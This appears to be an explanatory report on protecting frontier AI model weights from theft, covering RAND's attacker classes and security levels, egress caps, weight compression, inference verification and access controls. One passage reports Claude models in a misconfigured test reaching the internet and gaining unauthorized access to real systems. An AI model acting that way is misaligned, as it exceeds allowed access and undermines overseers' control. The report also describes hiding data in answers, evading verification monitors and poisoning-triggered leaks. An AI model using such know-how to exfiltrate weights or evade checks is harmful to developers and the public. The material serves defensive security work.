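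A rival company has less to gain from stealing a model that is already on sale, because it can distill many of the model's skills and its own next model may catch up within months. Theft would still save it time and training costs, and would give it the abilities that the developer's filters prevent it from distilling.

Weight security matters most for models that developers keep to themselves or share with only a few customers, because outsiders can't easily distill these models and there may be no open-weight equivalent. A state that learned the training methods would still need the chips and months to train a model, whereas it could use stolen weights as soon as it had them running. If a developer held a model back for six months, and open models took another six to match it after release, a state that stole it at the start would be a year ahead of anyone who waited for the open equivalent.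 Better defenses against distillation would lengthen that lead and give states more reason to steal weights.

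## Who might steal weights, and what would it take to stop them?

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. Developers and their critics mostly use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and describes a security level to match each class, SL1 to SL5. Google DeepMind has used these levels in its safety framework. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a proposal about models that companies use only internally, calls for enough security to stop an OC4 attacker.

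### How RAND made the scale

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier developers, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at one. The others were six government information security specialists, six experts from the security industry and two who study insider threats. Those who agreed to be named include Anthropic's Jason Clinton and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency. Almost half of the experts therefore came from companies that the scale would later measure. Those companies don't seem to have weakened the scale, since its upper levels require more than any company would find convenient.

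The team collected routes for stealing weights from publications and from the experts. It kept a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, and revised their estimates over several rounds and in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the published scores are rough averages of their opinions.

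The team then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose matching attacker had more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against. They adjusted the lists after further rounds of comment.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the largest operation it covers.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
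|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Insiders | Usually one | Varies | Much less | Access to sensitive systems |
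| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because RAND judged that stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

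The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency might run OC4 operations routinely and save OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state could therefore have 100 people spend a year trying to steal a model, even if the model were not one of its highest priorities.

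States also pay less for each attack than the budgets suggest, because an agency that already knows of a software flaw can use it again for almost nothing. A company might estimate that the same break-in would cost $500,000 because that is the price of finding the flaw.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's team grouped the 38 routes into nine categories, most of them familiar from ordinary computer crime and espionage. The cases below, nearly all from outside AI, come from the report's appendix.

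Four routes to stealing weights involve running unauthorized code. Hackers got into the password company LastPass this way, through media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the software had been available for more than two years but hadn't been installed. Four other routes involve misusing passwords and other credentials. The hacking group Lapsus$, which included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with tricks such as targeted fake messages. Another four undermine the system that controls access, as the CIA and German intelligence did when they secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines and weakened its products.

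Three routes avoid the main defenses. For example, a thief who stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs got a copy of records on 17.5 million people. Five routes are specific to AI. In 2022, someone slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, and it extracted data from the machines that installed it. Distillation is also in this category. Three routes reach data or networks that should be inaccessible to outsiders. For example, the security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software built to get into computers with no network connection.

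Seven routes are physical. Burglars, for example, broke into a Chicago data center four times in two years. Three routes go through suppliers, as when hackers broke into the retailer Target's heating and cooling contractor before stealing Target's customer data. The last five use people, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, who spied for it from inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

The experts scored each route from 1, up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, more than 80%. An attacker succeeds if the attack brings them closer to the weights, even if they would still need other attacks to get them. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. Averaging RAND's scores within each category shows how the odds change from class to class:

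| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Avoiding the main defenses | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Reaching closed data or networks | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
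| Physical access | 7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Using people | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Amateurs have no attack route with better than a 60% chance of success. Professional opportunists have two, which are exploiting software that the victim has not updated and tricking employees. Crime syndicates and insiders have 13, ordinary state operations have 18, and top-priority state operations have 29.

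Criminal gangs are already good at stealing credentials, so states have little advantage there. States have a clearer advantage in recruiting people, getting into buildings and reaching isolated networks. Nine attack routes get the lowest score for every attacker up to OC3 and score higher only for states (RAND counts eight in its text but lists nine in its table). They include placing an agent among a company's job applicants, gaining leverage over the company as an investor, and an armed break-in.

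States also have more zero-days. RAND rates a crime syndicate's chance of having a large supply at 20–40%, compared with 60–80% for an ordinary state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one. Some states can gather them by law. China, for example, requires people who find software flaws to tell the government before telling the maker. An attacker with two zero-days may get past one defense and be caught by the next, while one with 50 can also defeat the monitoring software.

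The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states. RAND thinks the scores for states may be too low, because many of the national security experts said most major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main measures it adds |
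|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic encryption; a log of who opens the weights; a second login step; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys; checks for stray copies; outside testers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central stores; no direct reading of the weights, even by authorized staff; approval by a second person; staff screening |
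| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; no phones nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation from outside networks, or special hardware that runs the model but cannot release the weights; armed guards |

SL1 and SL2 require ordinary good security practice. SL2 is difficult because that practice has to be applied everywhere, and a determined opportunist will look for any account or server that someone missed.

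At SL3 the defender must assume the attacker is already inside, or knows the system better than the people who built it. The company therefore reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. It also gives outside testers employee logins and the system's design so they can find out what an insider could do.

At SL4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's operator. It was one of the few measures the experts overwhelmingly supported, although RAND described it in 2024 as not yet ready for production on AI chips.

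At SL5, the weights can leave the isolated network only inside special hardware, which nobody had built for AI models as of 2024. Even isolation can fail. One expert told RAND that tests find unintended connections about 300 times a year on classified networks, which are supposed to have no contact with the internet.

The upper levels also call for more independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. The upper levels require extra layers because a state may have zero-days for several of them.

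A security level has to cover every copy of the weights. If a developer protects its training cluster at SL4 but a researcher's copy of the same weights at SL2, the weights are protected only at SL2.

### How the levels deal with insiders

RAND's experts worried about insiders more consistently than about almost any other threat. A spy recruiting an employee can hide who they work for and invent a cause that appeals to that employee. For example, someone who believes AI is moving too fast might help a supposed activist even if they would never help a foreign government.

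At SL1, the company gives employees only the access their role requires and records which account opened the weights and when. This helps investigators after a theft but does little to stop a trusted engineer from stealing the weights.

At SL2, the record is harder to tamper with because the system can add entries but not edit them. The company also sends its staff fake phishing messages and trains those who fall for them. These steps mostly guard against careless employees. RAND does not include deliberate insiders among the threats that SL2 should stop, and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

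Most of the protection starts at SL3. The company checks every employee's background and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It limits how many people have each kind of access. For example, no more than 20 can copy the weights, and they need several people's approval each time. It also teaches staff what to report. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The company may also plant a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many of the experts thought such traps ineffective.

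SL4 has to defend against insiders who work for a state. RAND estimates that an ordinary state operation has a 40–60% chance of placing an agent through the hiring process, compared with less than 20% for a crime syndicate. People with direct access to the weights go through a reliability program, with some monitoring, like the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Changes to the code that protects the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one. Guards and locks prevent even two people acting together from reaching the machines without further approval. Employees also learn how to report a suspicious senior manager to the FBI.

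At SL5, nobody works on the system alone. The company provides personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, since a state might threaten someone it cannot bribe. If the weights are stored in hardware that cannot release them, even a group of corrupt employees could use the model only in ways the hardware allows. RAND considers this hardware far more robust than the other measures it recommends, because it relies less on anyone's honesty.

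RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders in general, but ASL-3 is not meant to stop those with the most access.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

RAND describes the burden of the upper levels mostly as added staff and lost convenience. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company if that is more. SL4 calls for about 100, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level attacks. The security team can also veto product decisions, and the company accepts slower work to prevent leaks.

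Two of the SL4 requirements would force developers to change how they build and serve models. Popular machine learning software depends on so much other code that it would probably fail the security review, so a company would have to secure that code or write its own. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services cannot isolate the weights well enough, although a specialized service might. This is a serious obstacle for developers who serve their models from rented data centers.

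In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent steps, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, and thought developers could take most of them within about a year. But it called SL5 "currently not possible" and suggested that the missing protections might take five years to develop, which would mean 2029. It doubted that developers would start that work on their own initiative.

Developers begin to need government help at SL4, where RAND wants counterintelligence agencies to support staff vetting if possible. At SL5, RAND thinks developers will likely need help from the national security community. Governments can run security clearances and know of attack methods that have never become public.

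RAND has since published two additions. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. Drawing on 20 experts, it identified 44 ways to obtain them, including conversations with former employees and glances at a screen. It keeps the same five attacker classes and proposes a parallel set of levels for secrets. The highest of these could require separate suppliers for different projects, limits on researchers' travel and even living quarters on site. Special buildings and a supply of cleared staff take years to arrange, so the paper advises companies that might need them to start planning now. It also notes that a company may choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its secrets.

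RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, revises the earlier verdict on SL5. It describes a data center for running finished models that could withstand attacks by the most capable states and that a company or government could build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into separate zones and connects them with devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical parts. Because the design requires limited connections, fixed software and tight control over who can enter, the report recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

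This is progress, but it doesn't show that a developer could run its whole business at SL5. The design leaves out training and most research, and the planned next step is a detailed design and a prototype. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to cover the rest, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes work on a standard.

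### How much a level tells you

RAND's team offered the lists of measures as rough guides, not as a complete standard or a basis for certification. Irregular, the security company headed by co-author Dan Lahav, calls them "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same word two years later.

The definitions also become more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was already enough to stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore best read as informed guesses. RAND could hardly have tested them, since no developer had an SL5 system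 and attackers do not disclose their results.

Even a correct list would provide little information about a particular attack. If a developer's defenses stop 95% of ordinary state operations and states make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A country that can run more than 100 such operations a year could keep trying.

A single number also doesn't show where a company is weak. Excellent defenses against hackers do not make up for an engineer who takes bribes, and a developer could meet most of the SL3 list while missing the one measure that mattered. RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belong on the list than on which matter most. A claim to have reached SL3 is therefore more credible if outside testers have tried to steal the weights than if the company has only checked off the measures on the list.

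The scale leaves out some threats. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government were willing to use police, courts or soldiers against it.

Some of the 2024 scores already look out of date. RAND gave industrial spies only a 20–40% chance of succeeding through distillation, and even top-priority state operations no more than 60%. The Chinese campaigns that Anthropic and the US government have since described seem to have needed fake accounts and persistence more than a state's resources. They may not have fully reproduced the American models, which is RAND's definition of success, and some probably cost more than an OC3 budget. RAND had noted that the feasibility of distillation could change very quickly.

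### Attackers with AI

RAND's attacker classes are defined by people, time and money, and AI can now replace some of each. In the British and American tests of 2026, the best American models completed most of a simulated attack on a company network. An open-weight model produced Firefox attacks for Epoch AI at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, which is the entire budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker.

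Testers are struggling to keep up with this progress. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The article also reported that Irregular had released a new test in June of whether models can run code on someone else's machine, gain greater privileges and reach a restricted network. A weight thief might need to take any of these steps.

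RAND's definitions still partly apply when attackers use AI agents. OC1 is labeled "amateur", but the categories depend on the size and skill of the operation. If one person's AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals, that person is running something close to an OC3 operation. SL3 would still be the right defense, but many more people could mount such an operation. A developer that settled for SL2 because few criminals would bother with its models might have to reconsider.

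Cheap zero-days would be harder to defend against. In 2024 RAND reported prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so an OC2 attacker could afford at most one of the cheapest. If AI makes them much cheaper to find, a criminal gang could build up a supply that RAND expected only states to have. SL3's two independent layers are meant for attackers who occasionally have a zero-day. Against a gang with dozens, a developer might need SL4's four layers, and attacker classes would no longer match security levels.

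Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and because open-weight models lag behind frontier models, frontier developers have a head start on most criminals. That head start helps less when the flaw is in a supplier's product and the supplier is slow to fix it.

AI does less to close the gap between criminals and the most capable states. It does little to help a gang tap a cable or break into a guarded building, and it cannot provide the legal cover and intercepted communications that a state already has. Many of the attack routes that RAND reserved for states depend on such physical access or state powers. Amateurs and small gangs will most likely move up RAND's scale quickly in the digital categories, while its top level, OC5, remains out of their reach.

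RAND's own work contains a hint of such a shift. In 2024, the experts it consulted gave amateurs less than a 20% chance of exploiting weaknesses in the software supply chain. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted thought that even amateurs could do so. The comparison is loose, because the later group rated the theft of secrets, gave yes-or-no answers and included different people.

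A developer's own AI tools can also create new ways for secrets to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show an employee information the employee isn't allowed to see, and that an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets when triggered. Their fourth level for secrets bans AI coding assistants that run on third-party machines.

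## How do limits on outgoing data protect weights?

An attacker who has broken into a developer's servers still has to get the weights out. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that either someone carries the weights out of the building or they leave through the data center's internet connection. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a computer system in a given time, slows the second route. It can work even if the attacker controls every server inside, as long as they don't control the device that enforces the cap.

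### Why size helps the defender

Most stolen data is small. A thief can send a dissident's emails or a program's source code over almost any connection in minutes. But one terabyte of weights is as large as about 330 million pages of plain text, and a customer rarely asks for more than a few pages at a time.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) made an early, detailed case for using this difference. Much of the text a model handles is input, which doesn't need to leave the data center, and the answers compress well. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on earth. Under optimistic assumptions about compression, the books would total about 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

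Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat a data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defense without strong guarantees. Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic because OpenAI's models seemed to be getting smaller. Model sizes made public since then support that doubt, since even Kimi K3 takes up only 1.56 terabytes. But recent models write long chains of reasoning that customers never receive, so a smaller share of the text they generate leaves the data center.

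### Blocking first, then capping

Administrators usually start by blocking all outbound connections from the machines that hold the weights. They then allow only the connections the work requires, such as the one to the gateway that passes answers to customers. This stops an intruder from uploading the weights directly to an outside storage account. The cap on outgoing data then applies to the remaining connections.

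Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments that hold its weights, and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. If outgoing traffic rises unusually, security systems can block it. To set the limits, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and how, which also improved its ability to detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed.

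In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic said more modestly that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither account includes the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

A cap also needs exceptions, because the developer has to send terabytes of weights to each new data center that will run the model. An attacker who can imitate such a transfer avoids the limit. Requiring a second person to approve these transfers helps prevent this. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

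### How long a theft takes

The minimum time to steal a file of weights is its size divided by the permitted rate of outgoing data. One terabyte at 10 gigabytes a day takes 100 days, but a thief who can compress the file needs less time.

| What leaves | At 1 GB a day | At 10 GB a day | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 1,000 days | 100 days | 10 days |
| The same, compressed 16 times | 63 days | 6 days | 15 hours |
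| The same, compressed 100 times | 10 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |

Limiting outgoing data slows a theft, which gives the security team time to notice and respond. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the delay can also make the theft pointless, because the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. For instance, a thief who wants a model's hacking skills gains little if copying the weights takes more than about half a year, because open-weight models lag frontier models by about that long. To stretch the theft of one terabyte to 180 days, a developer would have to cap traffic at about 5.6 gigabytes a day. If the thief could compress the weights 16 times, the cap would have to be about 350 megabytes a day.

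A busy service can't set its cap that low. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A cap that lets all the text through would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter on the post put both figures at one to ten terabytes, counting only one data center's text. Separate caps at each site would help, but an attacker inside several sites could take a different part of the weights from each.

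These are worst cases, because an attacker could use the whole allowance only by displacing every customer's answer, and people would notice the service failing.

Developers can also compress answers before they cross the boundary and restore them outside, which allows a lower cap. In Rinberg's summary of experiments from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), compressing ordinary chat text with a language model would extend the time needed to steal the weights from one day to about five, and adapting that model to the subject would extend it to ten. For math and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer more concisely before compression would extend it to about 20 days.

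A more extreme method could in theory give 250 days. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, then improves it using ten yes-or-no replies from the large model inside, so only ten bits have to leave. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Customers who pay for the large model would often get worse answers, and Rinberg says the method isn't ready for use.

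### How far a thief could shrink the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) examines how much compression could speed up a theft. Developers compress models to run them cheaply, and the compressed model has to work well right away. A thief can accept more damage from compression and repair the model with further training after the theft.

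The team tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The original models use 16 bits per parameter. The team measured the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
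| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

These results don't support the paper's claim of 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, where the compression is closer to 14 times. That model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, but it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The larger model lost 22 points when compressed 11 times. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover some of that loss.

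The claim of 100-fold compression is based on a third model, Llama-3-70B. The researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the match stayed good even at 160-fold compression. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model still works. Still, the result suggests that large models may compress better than small ones.

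Compression also saves less when the weights are already stored at low precision. Kimi K3 uses about four bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it by a factor of less than four, to roughly 400 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take about 40 days instead of 156, if a model of that kind could still work after that much compression. A cautious developer should still assume that attackers will compress weights more effectively than a first academic attempt.

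Brown and colleagues also modeled the theft of a 3.6-terabyte model by an attacker who hides data in the answers to 200,000 accounts. They assumed that a tenth of each answer could carry hidden data and that the thief compressed the weights 32 times, at a real cost in quality. Their assumptions give these times:

| What the service sends each user daily | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
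| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output therefore matters even more than compression. The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound, so that only a small amount of text has to leave the machines that hold the most valuable weights.

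The thief's chance of success also depends on how likely the developer is to detect the leak. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing it each day, the 188-day theft succeeds about 83% of the time, compared with about 15% if the daily chance is 1%. The paper assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves, although larger leaks should be easier to spot.

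### Three defenses against a compressed theft

Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but the increase in difficulty was only 3–10%, which would lengthen a 100-day theft to at most 110 days.

The researchers also tested a proposal to keep changing the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together. An attacker can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form. The researchers recovered a single layer easily, though relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defense isn't enough by itself.

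The third defense was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full mark survived a short period of further training. Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the three defenses because it is effective and takes little compute. However, they did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and it only identifies a copy after the theft. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. That might happen if a criminal published them, but a state would probably keep them secret.

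### Checking that answers come from the right weights

A service must send answers to its customers, and an attacker inside it can hide data in those answers. Where two words would work equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. Simple filters catch long strings of numbers, and Karvonen's filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but a careful attacker can keep the text natural.

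Inference verification is a stricter check (inference means running a finished model). A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second computer should produce the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose that the developer log all three along with each answer. A separate, trusted server then regenerates a random sample of the answers and compares them with the originals. If an attacker has changed words to carry data, the two versions will differ.

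Answers can also differ occasionally without tampering. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the researchers sent one of OpenAI's models the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5% of the points they passed through. The checking server has to allow for these differences, which gives an attacker a little room to hide data.

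The researchers calculated that, for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, data leaked through this room would make up less than 0.5% of the traffic at most. If a service sent out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes the thief can't compress the weights. Compressing them by a factor of 14 would cut the time to about two weeks, although a real attacker would probably fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

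The check takes fairly little compute because a model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one. The developer also needs to check only a fraction of the traffic. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Deciding when to raise the alarm is harder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method of Rinberg and colleagues with an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, this rule missed every leak and raised a false alarm on all the honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had left the choice of rule to the developer, so the result shows a failure in one way of using their method.

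The new test instead adds up weak evidence across many answers. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1% as long as traffic resembles the sample used to set it up. In simulations with four models, it caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

An attacker who knows the seed can change only the tokens where an honest server might also have differed. The test caught some of these leaks and missed others. On one model it caught none within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at two bytes per token, could leak about 1.9 gigabytes a day. Leaking one terabyte would take about 530 days, or 38 if the attacker first compressed it by a factor of 14. The attacker would have to alter every answer the company sent, and longer monitoring might catch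 them.

The October 19, 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype that runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic with a cryptographic mark that reveals any later change. The signatures have caught one very rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because there are several ways to gain high confidence in the outputs.

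This is evidence that the method can run at a frontier developer. The update doesn't show how well the prototype would detect theft, because it gives no figures for the share of traffic checked, false alarms or how much data could still leak.

### What these limits cannot stop

Inference verification works only if the attacker hasn't also taken over the checking server or the logs, and can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the checking server its own team and isolated hardware, which is practical because the server can run simple code and has little to send out. They also assume the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as varying the time between words to spell out a message.

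Caps and verification cannot stop someone from carrying off a drive or a server. Greenblatt thinks that forcing thieves to do this would still be a major gain. That is true for criminals, who RAND's experts thought were unlikely to succeed by most physical routes, but much less true for the most capable states. Protection against physical theft requires guards and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted.

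An attacker who controls the servers may not need to steal the weights, because they can run the model there. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem, but less harmful than theft because the developer may eventually notice and cut off access. Distillation also remains possible, because it uses genuine answers from the right weights.

Caps on outgoing data do little to protect small files. A team that adapts a public model with private data may store its changes in an add-on of only 100 megabytes, which an attacker could copy in 2.4 hours under a cap of one gigabyte a day. Encryption keys are even smaller, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system needs only the key to read them.

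A limit also fails if someone sets it up wrongly or leaves a way around it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security tests in which an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. As a result, Claude models reached the internet, and they then gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Those were test environments, but the boundary around a weight store also depends on correct settings.

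## How can access rules and hardware protect weights?

A cap on outgoing data matters only after an intruder has reached the weights. Access rules make that less likely, mainly by limiting what an intruder can do with any one stolen account. Protective hardware guards the weights while a chip is using them, since the chip has to decrypt them first, often in a building that belongs to another company.

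### Fewer copies and fewer open accounts

According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), many people have access to a language model's weights because many teams help build it. The company's first line of defense is "least privilege", which means that people have access only while they need it. A dedicated team monitors how they use this access and looks for permissions to remove.

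Deleting spare copies of the weights hinders thieves who look for the least protected one. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 task force, said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, where a burglar or malware might reach them. Researchers without local copies have to work on shared servers, which is less convenient and may mean waiting for a free machine.

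Removing accounts hinders both thieves who steal passwords and insiders whose jobs don't involve the weights. How much this slows research depends on what the company restricts. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programs do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". Restricting only the weights should slow research much less, since most researchers need to use the model but don't need the file.

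Time limits on access reduce the risk further. Suppose 50 engineers sometimes need the weights. If their access is permanent, a thief can use any of the 50 accounts at any hour. If each engineer instead gets access for eight hours a week, an average of only two or three accounts give access to the weights at any moment.

### A second person's approval

Two-party authorization makes a single stolen account less useful. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief who controls one account still has to deceive a second person or take over their account. Permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open sessions to watch.

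The main drawback of requiring approval for access is that researchers have to wait. An engineer whose training run fails at three in the morning has to find a colleague who is awake to approve the request. Frequent requests also weaken the check, because someone who approves ten a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) withholds some details of the system for public safety, so outsiders can't judge how carefully approvers review requests.

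Approval rules apply only to people. The servers that run a model load its weights automatically, so a thief who controls the software on those servers may not need anyone's approval.

### Control over software and code

Allowlisting lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. It hinders attackers who get malware onto a laptop, though Anthropic claims only that it helps block "less sophisticated malware". An attacker with a zero-day in an approved program could bypass it. Allowlisting inconveniences researchers more than other staff because they often try new tools, each of which may need approval first.

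Reviewing changes to the code that stores and guards the weights helps prevent an intruder or a corrupt engineer from quietly adding a way around the other controls. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, requires engineers to sign their changes cryptographically, and assigns critical files to particular teams. Claude helps review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. The company says these measures don't significantly slow its engineers, but it gives no figures.

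### What happens when a thief takes over an engineer's account

At a company with the controls that Anthropic lists in its *Risk Report*, a thief might try to use the account of an engineer who is allowed to request the weights.

| What the thief tries | What gets in the way | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the password with a fake login page | The security key works only with the real site | Stopped |
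| Putting spying software on the engineer's laptop | Only approved programs run | Stopped, unless the thief has a suitable zero-day |
| Using a stolen login from another computer | The system accepts only approved devices and networks | Stopped |
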